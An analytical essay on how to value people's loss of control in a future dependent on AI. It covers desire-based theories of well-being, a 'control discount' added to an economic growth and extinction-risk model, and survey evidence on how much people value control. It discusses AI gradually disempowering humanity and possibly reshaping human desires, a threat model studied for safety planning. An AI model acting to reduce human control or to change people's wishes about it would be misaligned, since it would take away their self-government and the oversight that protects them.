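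Two 2026 studies of today's assistants give some reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could change what people want for its own sake. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who appeared to follow an assistant's scripts, and *Why Put in This Much Effort?* describes a student who felt too dependent on AI to work alone. The users and the student all relied on AI in making choices. The student's judgement had not changed, but their willingness to act on it had weakened, which looks more like Elster's adaptation than like manipulation. Neither finding comes from measuring people's desires before and after they used AI, so the findings only suggest that those desires may change.

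Surveys of contentment would be a poor check on any of this. Elster cites a classic study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of it were good. One explanation he considers is that when promotion becomes common enough, soldiers stop suppressing their wish for it. If the mechanism also works in reverse, people in the dependent world might report more satisfaction as they lost their last hope of regaining control.

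In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams suggest that something can be valuable even if nobody wants it, since people under a very oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom or the experience to know what it is. They also consider a compromise on which a thing has value only if someone wants it, but the strength of the desire doesn't determine how much value it has. The problem is that value could then drop suddenly. Control could be very valuable to people who wanted it only faintly, and worthless to their children, who no longer wanted it at all.

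### The desire machine

Forrester's *The Desire Machine* presents a thought experiment about adaptation, in which a little neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. She goes back to her life in the real world, but because she approves of everything as it is, she loses all motivation to change anything and sinks into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's machine, which supplies a false world to match a person's desires, this one changes her desires to match the real world. She is under no illusion and gets everything she wants, so the preference-satisfaction theory implies that her life is close to perfect, which hardly anybody would accept.

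The route to this conclusion starts from an ordinary question: when is it good for a person to change what she wants? Forrester considers judging the change by the desires she has beforehand. On that standard nearly every change looks bad, because people tend to bring about what they want, and someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to get it. Children would then be making a huge mistake when they give up wanting to be astronauts. (In the dependent world this reason is weaker, since wanting control there doesn't help anyone to get it.)

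Alternatively, we could judge the change by the desires she has afterwards. Suppose she could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. She would approve of whichever desire she acquired, so we need another reason to prefer one, and the obvious candidate is that woodworking is much easier to arrange. But if being easy to satisfy makes a desire better, the best desires are those the world has already satisfied, which implies that she should enter the machine.

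Some philosophers try to separate reasonable changes in a person's desires from unreasonable ones by requiring coherence. She shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, want an end without wanting the means to it, or want something while wishing she didn't. A change is reasonable if it makes her existing desires more coherent. The experience machine fails this test because it replaces her desires wholesale.

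Forrester has three objections to this. The test is modelled on how people revise their beliefs in response to new observations, and desires have no obvious equivalent of observation. The philosopher Dale Dorsey suggests using people's judgements of a life they have actually lived. But anyone who had lived in the desire machine would judge that life excellent, and each of us has only one life to report on.

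Another problem is that coherence is too easy to achieve. Somebody with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes. Coherence also can't explain why most of us were right to change our desires as we grew up, since an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five.

Forrester's last objection matters most for scoring futures. At best, the coherence test shows that a person shouldn't enter the machine. It doesn't show that life inside is worse, because a life spent there from the start would still contain more satisfied desires than one spent outside. A planner comparing two worlds wants to know how well people's lives go in each, and she can't learn that from a rule about how to change one's desires.

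The coherence test has two more weaknesses if the dependent world arrives slowly. Coherence theorists allow modest changes in desire that grow out of what a person already wants, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account people lose influence in small steps. If their wish for control faded at the same pace, each change might pass the test. Coherence also usually requires that people not want what they know to be impossible, so people who knew they could never regain control would be unreasonable to go on wanting it.

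Forrester prefers to change the theory. Fear fits its object if the object could do harm, and a belief is fitting if it is true. He argues that desires have a standard too, because to want something is to represent it as good. A satisfied desire then adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is:

well-being = the sum, over all satisfied desires, of how fitting each one is

In an invented example, a woman with 12 satisfied desires whose fittingness averages 0.8 scores 9.6. If the desire machine gives her 40 satisfied desires that average 0.2, she scores 8 and is worse off. The example also shows a weakness in the repair, because with 60 such desires she would score 12, and a machine that makes her want everything that happens could supply far more than 60. Forrester needs many of the new desires to count for nothing, and he does think that wanting the world's injustices to occur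 could not benefit her even when they occur.

Appealing to fitting desires gives up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's own attitudes settle what is good for her, because whether a desire is fitting doesn't depend on whether she has it. Forrester calls the departure partial, since what is fitting can differ between individuals. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. He thinks preference-satisfaction theorists should accept this much objectivity to avoid recommending the machine.

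Adopting Forrester's theory weakens the economist's position more than it seems to, because her reply was attractive for needing no objective list. To explain why it is a pity that people in the dependent world don't care about control, she now has to claim that control is a fitting thing for human beings to want, which is much the same claim a list theorist makes by putting autonomy on her list. The two views still differ, since on Forrester's theory control benefits only people who want it. His theory also distinguishes a woman who has never thought about governing from one who wants machines to govern her. The desire for machine rule may count for little, but the first woman has no unfitting desire to discount. Her desires for friendship and for playing the cello are as fitting as anyone's, and she isn't lethargic, so her case is very different from the desire machine.

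### Three generations

Suppose the dependent world arrives and lasts for three generations. Everybody wants comfort, health and company, with a combined strength of 10, and both worlds satisfy these desires in full. The first generation also wants control, with a strength of 2. Their children want it with a strength of 1, and their grandchildren don't want it. For simplicity, assume the dependent world removes control altogether. On Heathwood's scoring rule, a satisfied desire adds its strength and a frustrated one subtracts it.

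A year in the dependent world then scores 8 for the first generation, compared with 12 in the self-governing world, so the economist can easily record a loss. The grandchildren are harder to score because the result depends on whose desires she uses.

| Desires used to score a grandchild's year | Dependent world | Self-governing world |
|---|---|---|
| The first generation's | 8 | 12 |
| The grandchildren's own | 10 | 10 |
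| Informed desires, if everyone who knew both worlds would want control | 8 | 12 |
| Informed desires, if half of them would | 9 | 11 |

Using the first generation's desires means the loss always counts, but it also means measuring the grandchildren's lives by what other people wanted. Even within a single life, earlier desires are a doubtful guide. Heathwood imagines that all his life he has wanted rock and roll at his 50th birthday party, but a week beforehand his taste changes permanently to easy listening. Playing rock and roll at the party would not benefit him. Cases like this led the philosopher Richard Brandt to abandon the preference-satisfaction theory, which he had once defended. Heathwood thinks the theory can survive if it counts desires only while the person has them. The grandparents' wish for control would then be irrelevant to the grandchildren.

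Earlier desires seem more important when somebody else sets out to replace them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, adapts a case from Richard Arneson. A man who loves his husband, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that would leave him more satisfied but wanting only to read about science all day. The essay argues that if he prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him. He neglects nobody by refusing, since the new desires will then never exist.

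The essay's principle is that satisfying people's desires is good, while creating new desires in order to satisfy them is neutral. Under this principle, the first generation's loss counts in full, and the grandchildren's contentment doesn't make up for it. But the principle also gives no reason to wish that the grandchildren had a desire for control. Accepting it would affect much more than the treatment of control, because anyone who holds it must also be neutral about bringing happy people into existence. According to the essay, such views are likely to give less priority to preventing extinction, which carries great weight in Jones's model.

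Scoring the grandchildren by their own desires gives 10 in both worlds, so the loss disappears. This respects what they want, but it also gives credit for the kind of change the desire machine makes. A government could raise its score by schooling people out of their wish for control, without giving up any power. It is also unclear which desires are the grandchildren's own. If they had grown up in the self-governing world, they would probably have wanted control and had it, and they would have scored 12 by those desires.

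Whether 12 is better than 10 depends on what the numbers mean. If utility only ranks options for a person with fixed preferences, we can't use it to compare a life under one set of desires with a life under another. Elster thinks this kind of utilitarianism fails completely when preferences reverse with every change of situation. The older kind measures amounts of satisfaction, so it allows the comparison. An economist who uses Jones's score already adds up utilities across people and generations. But if she counts 12 as better than 10, every extra satisfied desire is a gain, and she could improve any world by teaching people to want more of what they already have.

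Appealing to informed desires seems to offer a way out, since it would count the grandchildren's own wishes, corrected for ignorance. Elster suggests giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both options than to those of people who know only one, and letting people experiment without commitment. He sees a drawback even where people can experiment, because those raised alternately in town and country would choose between them with better information but less character of their own. In the dependent world, the grandchildren could try self-government only on a small scale, perhaps in a village that AI systems agreed to leave alone.

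Better information may not settle the matter. Heathwood points out that a fully informed person could still change what she wants for its own sake, so informed desires may be no more stable than ordinary ones. He also denies that a person necessarily benefits from getting something she doesn't want but would want if she were better informed. If the grandchildren would want control only after an education they never had, giving it to them now might not benefit them.

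The economist John Harsanyi argued for using informed preferences instead of actual ones. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* replies that the same reasoning leads on to happiness. A planner who accepts this returns to hedonism, on which control matters only as far as losing it hurts. The paper adds that informed preferences can count the same welfare more than once when people care about one another. If a citizen wants self-government partly for her neighbours' sake, a planner who added everyone's preferences together would count the neighbours' gain as part of her welfare as well as theirs.

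Only the first generation would live in both worlds, and they would experience the dependent one as people who had just lost something. Their grandchildren would feel at home in it but would have nothing to compare it with.

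## What each theory does to the score

A modeller can put the whole dispute about well-being into one number. She gives a year in the self-governing world its usual value, u(c), and a year in the dependent world

(1 − λ) · u(c)

λ is the control discount, the fraction of flow utility that people lose when they lose control. If λ is 1, a comfortable year without control is worth no more than being dead.

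| Theory | Verdict on λ | What would fix its size |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Zero, or whatever people feel (below zero if they are relieved to be rid of decisions) | Measurements of mood in people who lose control, and in people who never had it |
| Preference-satisfaction | Depends on whose preferences count | Choices in which people trade control against money, plus a rule about which desires count |
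| Objective list | The weight of autonomy and achievement, times the part of each that people lose | Judgements about weights, and facts about which activities survive |
| Perfectionism | The weight of the capacities that people stop using, so larger for people with far-reaching aims | Evidence on what people do with their free time, and judgements about what it is worth |
| Views that rank control above comfort | No amount of consumption makes up for falling below a threshold of control | Where the threshold lies, and whether the dependent world is below it |

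Suppose, as an invented example, that losing control lowers satisfaction by a tenth of a point on Killingsworth's seven-point scale, where each doubling of income is associated with an increase of about 0.2 points. The loss is then equivalent to half a doubling of income, or 0.35 units of log utility. If the year scores 10, λ is 3.5%.

In the example of three generations, the first loses a third of a year's value (8 instead of 12), their children lose 18% (9 instead of 11) and their grandchildren lose nothing, judged by their own desires. The loss over all time is about 12% if each generation lasts 30 years, zero on the scale stands for death, and the modeller discounts the future at 1% a year.

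If a list theorist thinks autonomy and achievement make up half the value of a good year, and people lose a fifth of the value of each, λ is 10%. A perfectionist who counts achievement as a quarter of the river campaigner's well-being would get about the same figure, because she lost 41% of the value of her achievements.

### Break-even values

The dependent world is worse than the present if (1 − λ) · u(c) is below 6, the value of a year today. The break-even discount is therefore

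λ = 1 − 6 / u(c)

| Consumption per person (today = 1) | Break-even λ, log utility | Break-even λ, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 55 | 40% | 14.1% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14.3% |
| unlimited | 100% | 14.3% |

With log utility, a dependent world 55 times as rich as ours is better than the present unless λ exceeds 40%, and further growth raises that threshold. With γ = 2, the threshold is about 14%, however high consumption goes.

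With γ = 2, flow utility cannot exceed 7. Growth can therefore add at most 1 to today's 6, while λ removes a fraction of the whole 7. A discount of one seventh cancels the entire gain from growth.

The ceiling matters even more when both worlds are rich. At 55 times today's consumption, flow utility is already within 0.02 of the ceiling. If λ is above about 0.3%, no increase in consumption could make the dependent world as good as the self-governing one. With log utility, extra consumption can always make up the difference, but the amount needed rises quickly with λ. The dependent world would need three times the consumption of the self-governing world if λ is 10%, and about 150 times if λ is one third.

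One seventh is also the highest extinction risk that a planner with γ = 2 would accept to get unlimited consumption instead of today's level forever. Reducing the value of every future life by a fraction λ lowers the expected score exactly as much as a probability λ of losing all those lives. Jones's extinction cutoffs are therefore also break-even discounts.

This makes it possible to compare the dependent world with ordinary growth instead of with the present. Suppose people could keep control and have consumption grow at 2% a year, or lose control and have unlimited consumption at once. With γ = 2, losing control is better only if λ is below 7.1%, and with γ = 3 only if it is below 2.6%. But if AI also halves the death rate and people live to 200 on average, the break-even λ with γ = 2 rises to 30%, so longer lives can make up for much more lost control than higher consumption can.

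All these figures depend on how much a year of life is worth. The break-even discount for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption would be 25% if a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, and 9% if it were worth ten. People who value their lives highly have less to gain from growth, so a smaller discount cancels the gain.

We can check whether a given λ is believable by asking how much consumption an average American today would give up to keep control. With γ = 2, someone with a λ of 7.1% would give up 30%, and someone with a λ of one seventh would give up 46%. With log utility, someone with a λ of 40% would give up 91%. Few people would give up that much for a vote and a job that matters, although some have given up more for their country's independence. A λ of 40% is hard to defend on any theory without a threshold, so with log utility most people should think the rich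 dependent world is better than the present. The comparison is much closer with γ = 2.

### When to stop using AI

In Jones's simple model, a planner decides at the outset how many years, T, to use an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. Suppose that each year of use also carries a chance φ that people permanently lose control. If humanity survives, the chance that people still govern themselves after T years is e^(−φT). The expected score becomes

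EU = e^(−δT) · [1 − λ(1 − e^(−φT))] · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The new term, in square brackets, is the average share of flow utility that people keep. It starts at 1 and falls towards 1 − λ as dependence becomes more likely.

To find the best T, take the logarithm of the expected score and differentiate with respect to T. N and ρ drop out. Consumption growth raises the score at the proportional rate g · c · u′(c) / u(c), which is g / v(c). Extinction risk lowers it at the rate δ, and the bracketed term lowers it further. The planner should continue as long as

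g / v(c) > δ + λφe^(−φT) / [1 − λ(1 − e^(−φT))]

When λ is zero, this is Jones's rule of stopping when v(c) reaches g/δ. At the start, when T is zero, the right-hand side is δ + λφ, so a 2% chance of losing a third of life's value counts the same as a 0.67% chance of losing all of it.

This example assumes 10% growth, a 1% yearly extinction risk, a 2% yearly chance of permanent dependence, and a λ of one third. At the start, v(c) is 6, so the left-hand side (the gain from growth) is 0.10 / 6, or 1.67%. The right-hand side (the expected loss from the two risks) is 1% + 0.67%, also 1.67%. Use therefore brings no net gain at first, and the gain from growth then falls faster than the expected loss. By year 20, the left-hand side is 1.25% and the right-hand side is 1.50%. Counting the risk of dependence therefore cuts the best period of use from 40 years to none.

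Smaller discounts shorten the period without eliminating it:

| λ | Best period of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Chance of dependence if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 55 | 33% | 55% |
| 10% | 30 years | 19 | 26% | 45% |
| 20% | 17 years | 5 | 15% | 28% |
| 25% | 10 years | 3 | 9% | 18% |
| One third | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who leaves λ at zero accepts more than a 50% chance that the survivors permanently lose control, because that outcome does not lower her score.

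With γ = 2, Jones's planner stops after four and a half years, or after three if λ is 10%. Whether she starts doesn't depend on γ, because v(c) is 6 today for any γ. She starts only if λφ is less than g/6 − δ, which is 0.67% a year. If λ is 10%, she refuses to start only when φ, the yearly chance of dependence, is at least 6.7%.

The drop from 40 years to none is partly due to choosing numbers exactly on the boundary between using AI and not using it. If the yearly extinction risk were 0.8% instead of 1%, the planner would use AI for 65 years with no discount and for about 14 with a λ of one third. In the model, she also chooses the stopping date in advance and everyone sticks to it. People who had lost control might be unable to switch the machines off, so the extinction risk would continue.

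### Where the weights could come from

Economists have tried to measure how much people care about control compared with other things. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, then gave 4,608 American adults imaginary choices between two options that differed on a few of them. One option might be "much higher" on health and the other "much higher" on control over one's life. Respondents chose for themselves in some questions and voted on national policies in others.

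The weights measure how far a rating of "much higher" moves a respondent's preference, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Aspect | Choosing for oneself | Voting on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose among them | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ability to shape and influence the things around one | 0.23 | 0.19 |
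| Material standard of living | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Having a role to play in society | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Freedom of speech and political participation | not asked | 0.29 |
| Average income in the nation | not asked | 0.17 |

Control over one's life counts for about two and a half times as much as the material standard of living. If a move to the dependent world greatly raised people's standard of living and greatly reduced their control, the total would be 0.11 − 0.27 = −0.16, and they should oppose it. But the move would presumably also make them much more financially secure, which adds 0.34 and turns the total positive. Losing many of their options subtracts 0.32 and makes it negative again.

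The last step may count the same loss twice, because having options and having control overlap. To test for overlap, Benjamin and colleagues propose asking people how much they value an increase in both aspects together, and checking whether that is less than the sum of the values they give to each increase separately. A total like the one above can't be trusted until someone has run this test on the aspects related to control.

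The weights also apply only to small changes from where people are now, and the dependent world would be a large change. Benjamin and colleagues show that the weights still allow some comparisons if preferences are convex, which roughly means that people prefer a balanced mixture to extremes. If the weighted total falls, the person is worse off, however large the change, but if it rises, she may be better or worse off. The survey could therefore in principle show that the dependent world is worse than the present, but not that it is better.

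In a newer survey, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people rate 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100 and then choose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or five more of another. From 574,282 choices by 896 people, they estimate that family, money and health matter most. They estimate that one more point of children's health is worth 67 times as much to a parent as a point of the average aspect, while a point of social trust or social justice is worth only about a fifth to a quarter as much as the average.

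This result may not contradict the earlier survey, in which political freedom had a high weight. That weight came from votes on national policy, whereas the newer survey asked people about their own lives. People may care a good deal about political freedom as citizens without thinking it does much for them personally. We should expect this difference if losing self-government is mostly an injustice and only partly a loss of well-being, though the two surveys also differ in their samples and scales.

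For many aspects, an extra point matters more to people who have little. If that holds for control, weights from people who have plenty of it understate how bad it would be to lose most of it. But some people may have little of something because they never cared much about it, and they value an extra point less. In the dependent world, the first generation would probably value extra control more, and their grandchildren would probably value it less because they had never cared much about it. In the 2012 survey, having many options in life ranked fifth among the personal aspects for people over 45 and 35th for younger people, so the weight people give control may already differ between generations or change with age.

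People don't always choose what they say they would. Respondents may shade their answers to look good, for example by understating how much they want status or overstating how much they care about family. In the 2025 survey, differences in how embarrassing it is to want something explained about 15% of the variation in the weights. A revised version by Benjamin and colleagues gives estimates that range from taking the answers at face value to overcorrecting for this bias.

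None of these weights gives λ directly, because nobody in the surveys traded control against survival or a stated amount of consumption. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) comes closer. Representative samples in Brazil, France and the United States chose between imaginary societies that differed in income, inequality and political institutions. According to the University of Barcelona's *Citizens would only give up free elections in exchange for a threefold increase in income*, income would have to triple before people gave up free elections.

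That can be turned into a control discount by finding the λ at which three times today's consumption without elections is worth exactly as much as today's consumption with them:

(1 − λ) · u(3) = 6

Under log utility, u(3) is 7.1, so λ is about 15%. With γ = 2, u(3) is 6.67 and λ is 10%. Both values of λ are well above 7.1%, the level at which unlimited consumption stops being worth more than ordinary growth when γ = 2.

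These figures may be too high, because respondents were choosing between societies and their answers mix what is good for them with what they consider just. Only what is good for them belongs in λ. All three countries also hold elections, and people elsewhere may value them less. The figures may instead be too low, because people in the dependent world lose free elections and other things too, including most of their influence through work. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026) extends the method to eight countries, including Singapore and the cities of China. It varies personal income separately from the country's income, which suits u(c) better because u(c) depends on what each person consumes.

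A modeller also needs a way to measure control. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure for AI systems to pursue. For every goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would reach it, discounted for delay. They raise each probability to an exponent, for which they suggest 2, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm to get her power. Someone who could be sure of reaching any of 1,024 goals has a power of 10, and someone who could be sure of reaching any of only 32 has a power of 5. With an exponent of 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give a power of 0, while two certain ones give a power of 1.

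Because this measure counts goals a person might have, it falls when people lose control even if they no longer want it. This removes the incentive to teach people not to want control. But it weights every goal equally, so a thousand trivial choices would count for more than a few important ones unless the modeller leaves the trivial ones out. The modeller would still need a theory of well-being to determine what a unit of power is worth to the person who has it.

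### Choosing between theories

A planner has to choose before philosophers agree on which theory is true. If the two worlds have equal consumption, she doesn't need to know. Almost every view in the table implies that λ is zero or positive, so the self-governing world is at least as good on nearly all of them and better on several. This is Weijers and Nicholls's freebie again, and here it gives the planner a good reason to choose the self-governing world. The only exception is a hedonist who expects people to be happier without the burden of running things.

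If control costs consumption, she has to weigh the theories. A natural method is to average λ, weighting each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true. Suppose she gives hedonism a probability of 40%, the preference-satisfaction theory 25%, and objective lists and perfectionism 35% between them. With the illustrative discounts of 3.5%, 12% and 10% from earlier, the average is

0.40 × 3.5% + 0.25 × 12% + 0.35 × 10% = 7.9%

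With that discount, a planner with log utility and 55 times today's consumption would give up more than half of that consumption to keep control. A planner with γ = 2 would accept a fall from 55 times to about 1.8 times today's consumption to keep it. She would still prefer the rich dependent world to the present, since the 7.9% discount is below her 14.3% cutoff, but she would prefer ordinary growth with control to either.

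Averaging assumes that the theories share a scale. The planner has to suppose that a hedonist and a list theorist both put a year of ordinary American life at 6 and death at zero. That is reasonable, because both can accept the evidence on what people pay for safety. But a list theorist might say that people who take dangerous jobs undervalue their lives, in which case 6 would be too low on her theory.

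The planner could avoid the problem by acting on the theory she thinks most likely, which is hedonism. But she would then be ignoring the other theories, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that hedonism is false.

Views that set a threshold for control are harder to average. If no amount of consumption makes up for losing control, then even a 1% chance that such a view is true would outweigh everything else. The planner could limit its influence by treating a life below the threshold as no better than death, which sets λ at 100%. Giving the threshold view a 7% probability would then raise her average λ from 7.9% to about 14.3%, enough to cancel all the benefits of growth when γ is 2. She should therefore consider carefully whether the threshold view is plausible for the dependent world, where people keep their homes, friends and private choices. If the threshold is a life with some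 worthwhile options, most people there are above it.

Uncertainty also gives her a reason to delay, because people may understand well-being better in fifty years, and they could act on what they learn only if they still governed themselves.

### Whether one number can do the job

Many philosophers would object to λ itself. Some may think that self-government and comfort are too different to compare, so there is no answer to how much comfort would make up for a loss of self-government.

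People do make such comparisons when they have to. *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (Steigman 2025) reports on a study that asked Americans whether they would give up the ability to climb a flight of stairs in exchange for democratic freedoms, and about other trades between health, income, dignity and rights. Their answers followed consistent patterns. The choice of units may not matter much either. Benjamin and colleagues compare the problem to asking whether people value grapes more than watermelons, where the answer may depend on whether one counts pieces or pounds. When they repeated their ranking with a different unit, based on how much people's ratings vary, it hardly changed.

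Consistent answers show that people can rank options, but not that the ranking captures what the options are worth. In the 2025 survey, respondents could tick a box to say that a choice made no sense, for example because the two aspects go hand in hand. Someone might also answer every question and still feel that the answers were arbitrary. A survey built on finite weights can't identify someone who puts control absolutely first, because she would simply appear to give it a very large weight. Benjamin and colleagues think the high weights on freedoms give some support to the philosopher John Rawls's claim that most people would put basic rights ahead of other goods. The weights support that claim only in the loose sense that people value freedoms highly.

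A modeller who thinks the goods are only roughly comparable can use a range for λ instead of a single value. Suppose she can say only that λ lies between 5% and 30%. Throughout that range, the self-governing world is better than an equally rich dependent one, and with log utility a dependent world 55 times as rich as ours is better than the present. With γ = 2, the ranking of that dependent world against the present reverses at λ = 14%, which is inside the range, so she should say that she can't rank the two.

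Reporting λ as 7.9% is falsely precise because it hides how uncertain the inputs are. Changing γ from 1 to 2 moves the break-even discount from 40% to 14%, a bigger difference than the gap between the illustrative discounts for hedonism and objective lists. Economists still disagree about γ after decades of debate, and Jones made up the extinction risks.

The calculations are more useful for finding out which questions matter. Judging whether λ is above or below 14% is easier than estimating its value, and with log utility the planner may not need even that judgment. Leaving control out of the score sets λ to exactly zero, which is as precise as 7.9% and harder to defend. Someone who refuses on principle to put a value on control still has to decide how long to use the AI. If she stops after 17 years in Jones's model with the added risk of dependence, she has acted as though λ were 20%.
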